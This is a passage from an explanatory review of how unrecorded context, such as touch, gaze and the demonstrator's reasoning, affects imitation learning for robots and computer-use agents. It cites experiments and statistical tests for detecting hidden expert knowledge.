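The researchers then trained models on one set of robot demonstrations, using gaze from each device in turn to mark the important parts of the images. They tested the models on placing a fork in a cup with unfamiliar objects nearby. The models succeeded in 37.5% of trials without gaze, 81.3% with gaze recorded while people used their bare hands, and 18.8% with gaze recorded while people used remote control. Each figure comes from only 16 trials, but models did worse with remote-control gaze than with no gaze in all four tests. Asking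 people to look at the cutlery and its destination shifted their gaze back towards both, though the researchers didn't test models trained on that gaze.

### When the operator can't feel

When someone demonstrates a task by remote control, the recording can also include touch data that the operator never felt. A sensor on the robot's finger may record every contact while the operator feels nothing there. The demonstrations then show how a person does the task without feeling those contacts.

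Kota and colleagues studied this with a robot finger and a display of 32 tiny inflatable domes that reproduced the robot finger's pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip. Operators always felt the overall force through the controls, so the experiment varied only the pattern on the skin. Twelve people tried to press one of two adjacent buttons without seeing them. Without the domes, they often went past the button and had to reverse, or pressed at several places until one worked. With all 32 domes working separately, they finished 46% faster on average. In a second task, ten people rolled a peg they couldn't see, and they slipped off it more often without the domes.

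The difference carried over to models trained on the peg demonstrations, even though both models received the robot's touch signal. The model trained on demonstrations with the domes succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, and the other in 12 of 19. That gap could be due to chance, but the first model was also clearly faster, by 29%, and clearly moved more like a person using a bare finger.

Peng and colleagues come closest to separating what the file contains from what the operator feels. Operators steered a robot inside a simulator trained on real recordings to predict the next image and the forces on the robot's joints. The researchers trained models on 50 demonstrations from each condition and tested them on a real robot.

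| Task | Force neither recorded nor felt | Force recorded but not felt | Force recorded and felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 10/20 | 14/20 | 19/20 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 1/20 | 5/20 | 19/20 |
| Flipping a box | 8/20 | 6/20 | 16/20 |

Adding force to the recordings helped only a little when the operator couldn't feel it. Most of the gain came from letting the operator feel the force, which also raised the number of wiping demonstrations collected in ten minutes from 8 to 19. The size of the effect may be different on real robots, because a real whiteboard stops the robot's hand, while in the simulator an operator who felt nothing could keep pushing into situations that the simulator's training data didn't cover. The results in the first column also come from a different simulator that predicted only images.

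Two other experiments support the general finding. In *HapCompass* (2026), operators wore a device that indicated the direction of contact forces. On the only task used for this comparison, a model trained on their demonstrations succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on demonstrations without the directional cue. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) measured the operators' performance instead of a trained model's. Touch feedback raised nine operators' success rates by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points on six tasks, some with a real robot and some in simulation, but slowed them on tasks with several stages.

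*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) gave demonstrators a signal about whether a robot could reproduce their movements. When the signal came only through touch, their movements varied more, and the resulting model was worse at inserting a peg than one trained with visual feedback. Combining the two gave the best result. The touch signal warned of the robot's limits and did not convey the feel of the object, so the poorer result with touch alone doesn't contradict the other experiments.

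### A table-setting dataset with speech and body signals

Most of these studies add one sense at a time, but a dataset from the University of Bremen records many at once while people do an everyday task. *EASELAN* (Rammohan, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 people setting a table for two or four, for breakfast or dinner, formally or informally. Data are available from 78 sessions of six trials each.

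The 22 sensors included seven cameras, some fixed in the room and some giving a first-person view. Other sensors tracked the eyes and the position of the body, recorded sound, and measured electrical activity in the brain, the muscles that move the hands, and the skin. Participants thought aloud while setting the table and commented again afterwards. Software transcribed the speech, and people checked the transcripts. Annotators labelled the phases of the task, the actions within each phase, the individual movements, and the object in each hand.

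The dataset contains over 430 hours of sensor data from 468 trials. That would be nearly an hour per trial, so the figure presumably counts each sensor's recordings separately.

A researcher could use this dataset to check whether someone looked at the cutlery drawer before mentioning forks, or whether their muscles tensed before a plate moved. But none of the listed sensors directly measures touch or grip force. Muscle activity gives some indication of effort, but it doesn't show whether a glass is starting to slip.

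Researchers have used parts of the dataset to track objects, analyse how people walk and detect attention from brain signals. These uses don't show which signals would make a robot better at setting a table. To find out, someone would have to train the same robot with and without each signal, as Yang and colleagues did with touch.

### Can enough video replace the missing senses?

Plain video is much cheaper to collect than any of this. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment in which people produced 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 with a robot. Training on two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data gave a score of 128 points, compared with 74 for three hours of robot data. If variety matters more than detail, developers might do better by filming more people than by building better sensors.

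Models do improve steadily with more video. *HumanScale* (2026) pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of head-mounted video and measured their error at predicting a robot's actions after further training on robot data. The results fitted the formula

L = a − b ln D,

where L is the error, D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in video therefore reduces the error by the same amount, about 2.3b. *EgoScale* (2026) found the same pattern up to 20,000 hours when predicting human movements. Its pretrained model had a 54% higher average success rate on robot tasks than one without pretraining.

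Ma and colleagues trained a model on up to 50,000 hours of video. After further training on robot demonstrations, it succeeded 67.5% of the time on four real tasks with a changed tablecloth and lighting, compared with 2.5% for a model trained without the video. In a separate experiment, adding 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the success rate from 20.0% to 30.5% on 20 tasks for which the model had no specific training.

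A new tablecloth changes what the robot sees but hardly changes what it would feel, so the gain from 2.5% to 67.5% is little evidence about touch. Turning a key is a better test because it depends on contact, much as inserting a plug does. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of video from head-mounted cameras. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that the company compared versions trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, after giving each some robot training. Their average scores on 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%. The success rate for turning a lockbox key was 0% with up to 100,000 hours of video and 90% with a million.

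The lockbox result is the strongest evidence that a model can learn a task involving delicate contact mainly from video, but it is only one task, and the average improved much less. If the lockbox was one of the 14 tasks and all of them counted equally, it would account for about 6 of the 8 points gained between 100,000 and a million hours. The comparison also varied only the amount of video, so it can't show whether adding touch data would have produced the same success with less video or improved the other tasks. *HubEgo-100K* also cites a finding that too much human data relative to robot data makes performance worse, so more video doesn't remove the need for robot recordings.

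Practice by the robot is another possible substitute. A robot that can't feel which way a plug is misaligned can try moving it left and, if it doesn't go in, try moving it right. After a few failed attempts, the robot can see from the result what it couldn't feel. Like other on-policy training, this requires informative feedback and recoverable mistakes. Practice with a sturdy plug provides both, but a robot learning how tightly to hold an egg may break many in the process.

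A practising robot also doesn't have to rely on its cameras. Many arms can measure force through their own motors, and Peng and colleagues' robot did this without extra sensors. Practising in a simulator would avoid breaking real eggs, but Peng and colleagues point out that contact forces in physics simulators differ systematically from real ones. A robot that learned how hard to grip in a simulator might therefore still crush a real egg.

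## How can one tell that important information was not recorded?

In the experiments with plugs and whiteboards, the researchers knew which sense was missing because they had left it out. Someone who buys a file of the accountant's invoices has no list of what was left out. Every field may be filled in, with no sign that the driver pencilled a note about a cracked desk. But if unrecorded knowledge helped the accountant to be right, it can leave a statistical trace.

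### Swapping an expert's predictions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe a test that looks for this trace. For each case it needs the recorded features X, an expert's prediction Ŷ and the actual outcome Y. It tries to disprove a null hypothesis:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This means that the outcome Y and the expert's prediction Ŷ are independent given the recorded features X, so knowing Ŷ doesn't help someone who already has X predict Y any better.

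Suppose two cases have identical features but the expert made different predictions about them. If the null hypothesis is true, it is a matter of luck which prediction went with which case. The test uses this fact as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap its two predictions if the coin lands heads, and count the errors again.
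4. Repeat step 3 many times, and find the share of these swapped datasets that have fewer errors than the real one. A coin toss settles each tie.

A very small share means that luck is a poor explanation for the expert's record, so the expert was probably using something outside X.

In an invented example, an accountant predicted whether customers would pay each of 40 invoices on time. The file records the size of the bill and the type of customer, and the invoices form 20 pairs that match on both. In 12 pairs, the accountant made the same prediction for both invoices or both payments had the same result, so swapping the two predictions wouldn't change the number of errors. In the other eight, one invoice was paid on time and the other late, and the accountant predicted one of each, so both predictions were right or both were wrong.

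Suppose the accountant got seven of these eight pairs right. Random swapping has 2⁸ = 256 equally likely results. One of them beats the accountant with all eight pairs right, and eight tie with exactly one pair wrong. If each tie counts as half a win, random swapping beats the accountant (1 + 4)/256 of the time, or about 2%. So the accountant probably knew something that isn't in the file, such as which payments offices are slow.

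### Doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. Hospitals can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and sex. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a serious outcome, which they defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

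| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine characteristics, so no algorithm restricted to those characteristics could have told the patients in a pair apart. Swapping the doctors' decisions within pairs would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only two. None of the 1,000 randomly swapped datasets beat the real decisions. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would not see this evidence and might conclude that the doctors add nothing to the score.

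The test doesn't show what the doctors had noticed. It may have been whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and the patient's records may not either, but a doctor can ask the patient.

### Why a less accurate expert can know more

An expert can have extra information and still make poor predictions. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded part X and an unrecorded part U. Suppose a payment arrives X + U days late. The file shows that X is 8, and only the accountant knows whether U is +1 or −1. An algorithm predicts 8 days and is always wrong by one day. The accountant guesses 2 days when U is +1 and 0 days when U is −1, and is always wrong by seven days. But the accountant's guess reveals U, and adding 7 to it always gives the right answer.

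The doctors' low accuracy also reflects caution. They would rather admit several patients unnecessarily than send home one who is in danger, but both kinds of error lower accuracy equally.

Extra information may improve predictions only slightly, even when there is strong evidence that it exists. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers used an algorithm to sort the patients into seven groups, within which simple algorithms could hardly tell patients' risks apart. Adding the doctors' decisions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

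The doctors' judgement was much more informative in some groups than in others. Consulting doctors about only one of the seven groups would have automated 86% of decisions. Among patients who didn't need a bed, it would have cut admissions from 77% to 54%, while still admitting 97.4% of serious cases. Guidelines call for at least 99%, so a hospital shouldn't adopt this rule, but a similar analysis could show a data collector where to look for missing information.

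### What the test can miss

The test needs an outcome, such as a late payment, to compare with the predictions. Many written answers and preference comparisons have no agreed outcome.

The test also needs close matches, which are scarce even in simple data. When Alur and colleagues grouped 2,893 patients by the nine characteristics, most of the 669 groups had only a handful of people. Two screen recordings or videos will almost never match exactly. If the pairs match only loosely, the expert may be responding to a recorded difference, and the test can give a false alarm.

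Researchers can instead match cases that an algorithm scores alike. If experts can tell these cases apart, either they used information that wasn't recorded or the algorithm failed to use information that was. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), another follow-up by the group, compared radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better overall. But all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung in the same 148 patients, and three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of those who didn't have one. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so the algorithms had failed to use information that was in the images.

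The same paper describes people who guessed from a photo whether a group had solved an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm that used 33 features of the photos was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group of guessers. People's guesses still added information to the algorithm's predictions. In this case, the photos may have contained useful details that the 33 features left out, and someone could recover them without collecting new data.

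Finally, the test detects only information that helps to predict the outcome. Alur and colleagues cite a finding that judges gave young offenders longer sentences after a local university's football team unexpectedly lost. If the football results don't predict anything about the offenders, the test treats their influence as noise. A model trained to copy the judges would learn sentences that are too long on average, and the test would not detect the problem. Missing an unrecorded influence is fine when it is harmless, such as a demonstrator's preference for keyboard shortcuts.

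### When the expert's action changes the outcome

A demonstrator can affect what happens as well as predict it. If the accountant corrects an invoice and the customer pays promptly, the correction may have caused the prompt payment. Corrections would then be linked to prompt payment even if the accountant had randomly chosen which invoices to correct.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, prove that one can't tell from features, actions and outcomes alone whether an expert used hidden information to choose helpful actions. They adapted the swapping test to 20 kinds of advice from a Georgia State University programme in which advisers used automatic alerts to help students. Five kinds, which made up 67% of all the advice given, were linked to students' later grades or re-enrolment in ways that the recorded features didn't explain.

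Some of these links may have other causes. Students who plan to return are more likely to ask for a schedule, so a link between schedule advice and re-enrolment needn't reflect the adviser's insight. Three of the five kinds of advice were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers gave them to students who were already in trouble. The researchers also matched students mainly on what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser who simply reacted to last term's grades, which the university had on file, could therefore produce a positive result.

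The advisers' notes helped narrow down the explanations. Schechtman and colleagues read 1,594 comments and found references to personal circumstances, money problems and career goals. In an example based on a real case, a student couldn't walk long distances, so the adviser planned a schedule with classrooms close together. No statistical test could have identified that reason, but the notes contain only what the advisers thought worth writing down.

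Researchers can also ask demonstrators afterwards what they relied on, but the answers may be unreliable, since the golfers gave different accounts of their shots within ten minutes. Researchers could make the questions more specific by asking about matched pairs, for example, "These two invoices look the same on file, so why did you correct one and send a credit note for the other?"

Researchers can estimate the value of a missing cue once someone has proposed it and recorded it for some cases. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) calculates how much each candidate cue would add to people's decisions. In one task, people could have gained more than an AI system by using the fact that a face flickered. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to identify overlooked cues in text, which could help researchers find candidates in emails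 or notes.

### Hiding a field and retraining

Developers can test whether a recorded field matters by training models with and without it, as researchers did with touch. They can't do this for information that was never recorded, but a small pilot with an extra sensor can show whether a larger collection needs that sensor.

In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) used the method to test two related fields separately: touch readings and the overall force on the arm. A person steered a robot arm into a crowded cabinet to pull out a red object, while a screen showed a camera view, touch readings and warnings about excessive force. The researchers trained four models on the same 100 demonstrations. One model received both fields, one only touch, one only force, and one neither. In 40 trials per model, the model with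 both fields succeeded 80% more often than the one with neither, and either field alone also helped.

A field can look useless because another field duplicates it under the test conditions. *Adapt3R* (2025) removed a robot's readings of its own position, which the camera data arguably already contained. In familiar conditions, one model succeeded 91.6% of the time without the readings and 91.2% with them. When the researchers moved the camera a long way, it succeeded 45.2% of the time without them and 76.0% with them. A developer who had tested only the familiar setup would probably have stopped recording the robot's position.

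### Changing what people know

Another check is to give the same case to two groups of people and tell only one group the context that may be missing from the record. The context matters if their judgements differ by more than those of two groups given identical information, since annotators can disagree even when they know the same things. This method works even when there is no outcome to check the judgements against.

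Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) did something similar with comparisons of chatbots' answers in *Contextualized Evaluations*. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends partly on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. The researchers had language models write such details as follow-up questions and answers. They then collected judgements on three pairs of chatbots, with 100 questions per pair and three people judging each item.

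When the chatbots answered without context and only the judges received it, human judges' overall rankings didn't change. They preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% with it. AI judges preferred Gemini by 53% to 39% without context, but GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it. Human rankings reversed only when the chatbots also received the context and wrote new answers.

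The context may have affected people's judgements even where the rankings stayed the same, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. For another pair of chatbots, the share of ties rose from 4% to 18% when people had the context. People with the context also had an extra task, which was to check whether each answer met each condition before judging the answers. A cleaner test would ask both groups for the same overall judgement and compare the results question by question.

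The same idea applies to demonstrators. In *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame*, Chang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) used simulated teachers to show a robot how to insert a peg when its estimate of the hole's position was several millimetres off. One teacher knew the size and direction of the error and the other didn't. They trained the same kind of student on each teacher's successful demonstrations, with the same cameras and force sensor and about the same amount of data. At the largest error setting in the main test, the uninformed teacher's students succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the informed teacher's students succeeded 88.7% of the time.

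The uninformed teacher's students could see the hole, but their training included no examples of correcting for the error. Removing their cameras might have made little difference, which would have wrongly suggested that cameras don't help with this task. Hiding a field shows only how much a model gained from it in these particular demonstrations, so the test can underestimate the usefulness of a field that the demonstrator couldn't use.

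### Comparing prediction error with success

The error on held-out demonstrations, which the model didn't see in training, can also give a warning. In the braking example, a hidden hazard makes the expert brake in 30% of episodes. Even the best clone without that information has an average loss of

−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7) = 0.61,

however many recordings it trains on. With the hazard recorded, the loss could fall to zero. An error that levels off well above zero therefore suggests a missing cue, although harmless variation between demonstrators has the same effect.

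A low error doesn't rule out a problem, as the clones that copied their own previous actions in Pong showed. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the errors of 82 trained models with 930 real attempts to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. At the largest training size, the type of model with the lowest error was among the worst on the robot. Across all training sizes, this type succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of them the arm never left its starting position.

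The error couldn't reveal this failure because the person eventually moved the arm in every held-out demonstration. The recordings included the pause before the first movement. When Cowling cut that pause from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. One plausible explanation is that the person was deciding when to start, and neither the images nor the arm's position showed that decision.

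Part of the mismatch arises because the researchers scored different models' predictions over different lengths of time. But two models scored over the same length of time had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded 38% and 73% of the time, respectively. Nearly all of the difference in success came from how often the arm started moving. A gap between error and success can also come from a misleading input, small errors that build up, or test conditions that differ from those in the demonstrations. In this study, the tests took place in dimmer light. Because the gap alone doesn't identify the cause, it is a reason to watch what the robot does when it fails.

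### What dataset documentation says

Some gaps should be visible without an experiment, because documentation standards call for a description of how the data was made. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used template, covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses and maintenance. *TEDI* (2025) also checks whether the documentation includes annotators' demographics and feedback.

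Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, turned the template into a checklist and applied it to 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories.

| Information | Datasets that supply it |
|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has already been used for | 95% |
| How the data were collected | 53% |
| How the data were sampled, cleaned or labelled | 39% |
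| When the data were collected | 19% |
| Who cleaned or labelled the data, and their pay | 11% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

These figures cover only the page where users download each dataset, so an accompanying paper may contain more information. Most of the datasets also aren't demonstrations or human feedback. But other audits have found similar gaps. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found information about annotators in only 12% of the dataset descriptions it examined on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that about 41% of published papers describing annotated scientific datasets mention no method for checking the labels. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that all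 16 of the resources it examined for testing AI models described their sources, but they described their annotators less consistently.

What gets recorded depends heavily on the form a repository provides for describing datasets. Rondina and colleagues found information about who cleaned or labelled the data for 11 datasets, all on Hugging Face, which has a place for it in its standard description. They found none on the other three sites.

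Even a complete set of answers to the checklist would leave out much of the hidden context, because no question covers what the people who produced the data could see or already knew that the data don't include. The closest question is about missing values, which half of the datasets reported. In the invoice file, an empty quantity field would count as a missing value, but the manager's phone call wouldn't, because the file never had a field for it.

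## Do models learn more when the demonstrator's reasoning is recorded?

If the accountant had talked while correcting the invoice, the recording might have mentioned the manager's phone call, even though the file has no field for calls. Developers can collect reasoning like this in three ways. They can record what people say during the task, ask them to write a rationale afterwards, or have a model write reconstructed reasoning from the finished recording. When the accountant changes 8 to 7, the results might look like this:

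- spoken during the task: "eight desks... no, one came back cracked. Seven."
- written afterwards by the accountant: "I changed the quantity to match the delivery note, so that the customer would pay on time."
- reconstructed by a model: "The goal is to change the quantity to seven. The field shows 8, so the next step is to edit it."

The spoken words include the cause, but a stranger would struggle to follow them. The written rationale is clearer, though the accountant may have reconstructed it from the finished invoice. The model's version is the easiest to follow, but it leaves out the cracked desk.

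A text can therefore be easy to learn from even if it doesn't accurately describe what the person was thinking. There is fairly good evidence that reasoning text helps models, but much weaker evidence that it has to come from the demonstrator.

### What reasoning text can and can't add

Ordinary behaviour cloning raises log π(a|o), the log-probability of the recorded action *a* after the observation *o*. If the dataset also contains a thought *h* for each action, training can raise

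log π(h|o) + log π(a|o,h).

The model learns to write the thought first and then to choose an action that fits it. When it works alone, it has to write its own thoughts. Its overall probability of taking an action is then

π(a|o) = Σ π(h|o) π(a|o,h), summed over all thoughts h.

If the model fits its data perfectly, this sum equals the expert's average behaviour after that observation, and a clone without thoughts learns the same thing. In the braking example, the camera misses a hazard that is present in 30% of episodes. Suppose the drivers say "there's a hazard" whenever they brake. The clone learns to write that sentence in a random 30% of episodes and then brake. It is still right only 58% of the time, and when it brakes without a hazard, it now gives a false reason. It may also treat its own sentence as evidence of a hazard and keep braking.

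So recording people's reasons can't replace a cue the model will never receive. An accurate transcript of the accountant's reasoning could do harm, because a model without the delivery note would learn to mention cracked desks without any evidence of them. This prediction follows from the formula, and the experiments in this section don't test it.

Reasoning text can also help because real models don't fit their data perfectly, and the step from a full screen to a single click may be hard to learn from examples alone. If the delivery record is open on the screen, the thought "the record shows seven" splits that step into two easier ones, reading the number and then choosing where to click. People's reasons may also describe a habit the model can copy, such as checking the delivery record before trusting a colleague's draft.

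### A controlled test with artificial thoughts

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) tested whether a model learns better from demonstrations that include thoughts. They used BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms in which an agent follows written instructions to find, move or unlock coloured objects. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. Some mazes take hundreds of steps to solve.

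Hu and Clune generated the thoughts with code rather than collecting them from people. BabyAI includes a program that solves its mazes with hand-written rules, and they used more rules to translate the program's current plan into English. When the program was opening a red door to see what lay behind it, the thought read "open red door to explore". They generated a million demonstrations this way and added noise by giving each step a 1% chance of inserting a random thought and up to six random actions.

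The researchers trained one model on thoughts and actions and another on actions alone. A third model had the same design and number of adjustable parameters as the first but received no thoughts to imitate. It controlled for size, since a bigger model might do better for reasons unrelated to the thoughts.

The model trained on thoughts learned faster and performed better than the other two by the end of training. Each model was trained five times, and the reported p-value at the end of training was 0.008. This is the smallest possible value for the test with five runs on each side, so every run with thoughts beat every run without them. The lead over the model trained on actions alone grew when the mazes needed longer solutions, or the instructions were more complicated, than in most of the training examples.

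When Hu and Clune replaced the model's own thoughts with the solver's, the model succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest mazes, so its main weakness was in forming plans rather than carrying them out. An action also nearly always appeared in the model's thoughts before the model took it. The researchers prevented almost all forbidden actions, such as picking up a ball, by halting the model whenever a thought mentioned one.

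During training, an early version of the model always acted on the solver's correct thoughts, so it had no practice with wrong ones. In tests it sometimes switched back and forth between two bad plans without trying anything new. Gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the model's own during training greatly improved its performance. Human reasoning might cause the same problem if an editor removed all the mistakes from it.

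This experiment is good evidence that an accurate statement of the plan behind each action helps a model learn, but weaker evidence about human speech. The solver's thoughts were correct apart from the added noise, used the same phrases each time and accompanied every step. People who think aloud often go quiet, as the Game of 24 players did. Hu and Clune hoped that others would apply their method to online videos of people talking while they play or work. They expected the narration to include remarks like "please subscribe to my channel", and suggested using language models to filter them out.

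### Speech recorded during computer work

ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, has since used real speech to train UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers, phones and web browsers. According to ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), much of the available data recorded what people did but not why. Models trained only on such data tended to copy surface actions and produce unstable reasoning.

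The team first ran a pilot study in which it added reasons to previously recorded actions. It gave up because the annotators' original thoughts proved nearly impossible to recover. The technical report gives no figures for this pilot and doesn't specify who wrote the reasons, so the reported failure rests on practical judgement rather than measurement. The failure is consistent with the earlier memory experiments, in which students who described their thoughts straight after solving a problem left out many of the early steps.

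The team then switched to think-aloud, which worked as follows:

1. Annotators installed a recording tool on their own computers, where it ran alongside their normal work.
2. They spoke their thoughts while doing tasks, and the tool matched the speech to their actions on the screen.
3. Speech-recognition software transcribed the audio.
4. A language model rewrote the transcript as coherent reasoning.
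5. Software varied the wording and enriched the reasoning further.

Some of the annotators were experts who demonstrated complex tasks. Others were novices who had to work out unfamiliar tasks by exploring, making mistakes and searching the web. The novices' recordings show how to proceed without knowing the answer, which fluent experts rarely demonstrate. Novices may also have more to say, because fewer of their steps have become automatic.

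The rewriting makes the text easier to learn from, but it may also change the meaning of what the person said. If the accountant muttered "no, not a credit note", a language model asked for coherent reasoning would have to supply a reason without access to the accountant's memory of the customer. The finished text therefore mixes the person's words with the model's reconstruction. The technical report doesn't measure how often the rewriting added or altered a reason.

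It also contains no ablation that isolates the effect of the spoken reasoning. UI-TARS-2 scored higher than its predecessor, but the two agents differed in many other ways. The table gives success rates for the predecessor and for UI-TARS-2 before and after its final round of reinforcement learning.

| Test | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2, before | UI-TARS-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 42.5% | 43.0% | 47.5% |
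| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 64.2% | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 75.8% | 83.7% | 88.2% |

Before that final round, UI-TARS-2 was less than one point ahead of its predecessor on two of the three tests. If the speech data had helped much with desktop and phone tasks, the gap might have been bigger. But the speech data could have offset a loss from some other change, or made the later reinforcement learning more effective. Measuring its effect would require training the same agent with and without it.

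Reinforcement learning also gradually shortened the agent's written thoughts on computer tasks. The team suggests that once the agent could predict the right action, it could get the reward without much reasoning. Recorded reasoning may therefore be most useful early in training.

### Reasoning written by a model that knows the action

Developers can add reconstructed reasoning to existing recordings, even those made without a microphone. For OpenCUA, Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write this reasoning. At each step, the model received the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the code for the person's next action. For mouse actions, it also received a red marker on the exact spot and an enlarged picture of the surrounding area. It then wrote a thought leading up to that action.

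A model that has seen the demonstrator's action can write a thought that fits the action but doesn't justify it. If it knows that an accountant clicked on the quantity field, it can write "the quantity needs correcting" whatever the rest of the screen shows. An agent trained on this text learns to write that sentence before clicking, but doesn't learn to tell when a quantity is wrong.

Developers can reduce this problem by hiding the recorded action from the model. They give it the goal and the screen, have it write several thoughts, each followed by an action, and keep only the thoughts whose action matches the recorded one. These thoughts led the model to the right action from the information available, but they may not match what the person thought. The method also fails when the action depended on information the model doesn't have. If the goal doesn't mention seven and the delivery note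 isn't on the screen, the model will choose 7 only by luck, and any reason it gives will be invented.

Wang and colleagues changed other parts of the training when they added model-written reasoning, so OpenCUA's overall gain doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. Their narrower ablations are better evidence of its effect.

| What the researchers varied | Version | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
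| Style of reasoning in training | Short | 11.5% |
| | Long, with reflection on errors | 15.3% |
| Detail of reasoning in training | Thought and action only | 13.1% |
| | Mixture of three levels of detail | 18.5% |
| What the trained agent writes before acting | One sentence naming the action | 16.9% |
| | Thought, then that sentence | 18.5% |
| | Description of the screen, thought and sentence | 17.6% |

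The mixture combined the three forms in the last three rows. Training on it beat training on thoughts alone by 5.4 percentage points, even though the agent performed best when it wrote a thought before acting. Wang and colleagues think each level of detail teaches a different connection. For example, the short sentence is tied most closely to the action, while the description covers what is on the screen.

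The last three rows come from a single agent that the researchers told to write different amounts of text. Writing a thought first raised success by only 1.6 points, or about 6 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that the agent's results varied a lot between runs, so the gain could be due to chance. If writing a thought helps so little during a task, reasoning text may help mainly by shaping what the agent learns in training.

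More text didn't always help the agent. Descriptions of the screen often mentioned items unrelated to the task, which may have misled it. The agent also did no better with its full earlier thoughts than with short sentences about its earlier actions.

These findings are a reason for caution about very long reconstructions. Those in *CUA-Suite* average 497 words per step, which would take more than three minutes to say at a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. A whole task in the dataset lasts about 20 seconds, so nobody could have thought this text in words while doing the task, though it may still be useful for training.

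The OpenCUA ablations compare different kinds of model-written text, so they can't show whether people's own words would teach more. Recordings like ByteDance's would allow a direct test. Researchers could train the same model on one set of recordings with four kinds of text:

- no reasoning
- the raw transcript of what people said
- the transcript after a language model had rewritten it
- reasoning reconstructed by the same language model without the transcript

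If models learned more from the rewritten transcript than from the reconstruction, the advantage would come from what people had said, since a model would have polished both texts. If they also learned more from it than from the raw transcript, the polishing would have helped too.

### Do model-written thoughts resemble people's?

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared remarks generated by a language model with what students actually said. Ten university students thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The data contain 630 remarks, each followed by a step that the software marked right or wrong. The researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next remark, giving it either the student's previous remark alone or that remark along with the problem, the student's earlier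 entries and the software's feedback.

GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer and more orderly than the students'. After a student said "Two atoms", the model rebuilt the whole problem and worked through it step by step. It explained the full solution again when a student said "Let's get the second hint".

The researchers also used software that represents each remark as a list of numbers and scores how close two remarks are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The model's remarks averaged 0.16 against what the students said next, and 0.19 when the model had the extra information. It is hard to judge how low these scores are, because the paper doesn't report how closely two students would have matched each other. The results for coherence are clearer. The model's remarks followed on from the previous context more closely than the students' did, by 0.22 without the extra information and 0.44 with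 it.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average estimate of their chance of success was 69%, rising to 83% with more information. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, made similar overestimates.

The study covered only ten students and one subject, and the researchers deliberately kept the model's instructions simple. A more detailed prompt, or further training on real think-aloud data, might have produced more realistic remarks. The model also had to guess the student's next thought without seeing the next action, whereas OpenCUA's reasoning writer saw it. If GPT-4.1 had known that the student clicked for a hint, it probably wouldn't have solved the problem. But it might still have written a confident explanation of why a hint was sensible, with no sign of confusion.

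Hesitation can be informative, even though a developer may not want an agent to sound like a struggling student when it solves chemistry problems. A student who asks for a hint has noticed a gap in their knowledge, and an accountant who says "hang on, is that right?" has noticed a possible mistake. If reconstruction turns these moments into fluent solutions, the agent loses examples of when to stop and check.

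### Can a model explain experts better than they can?

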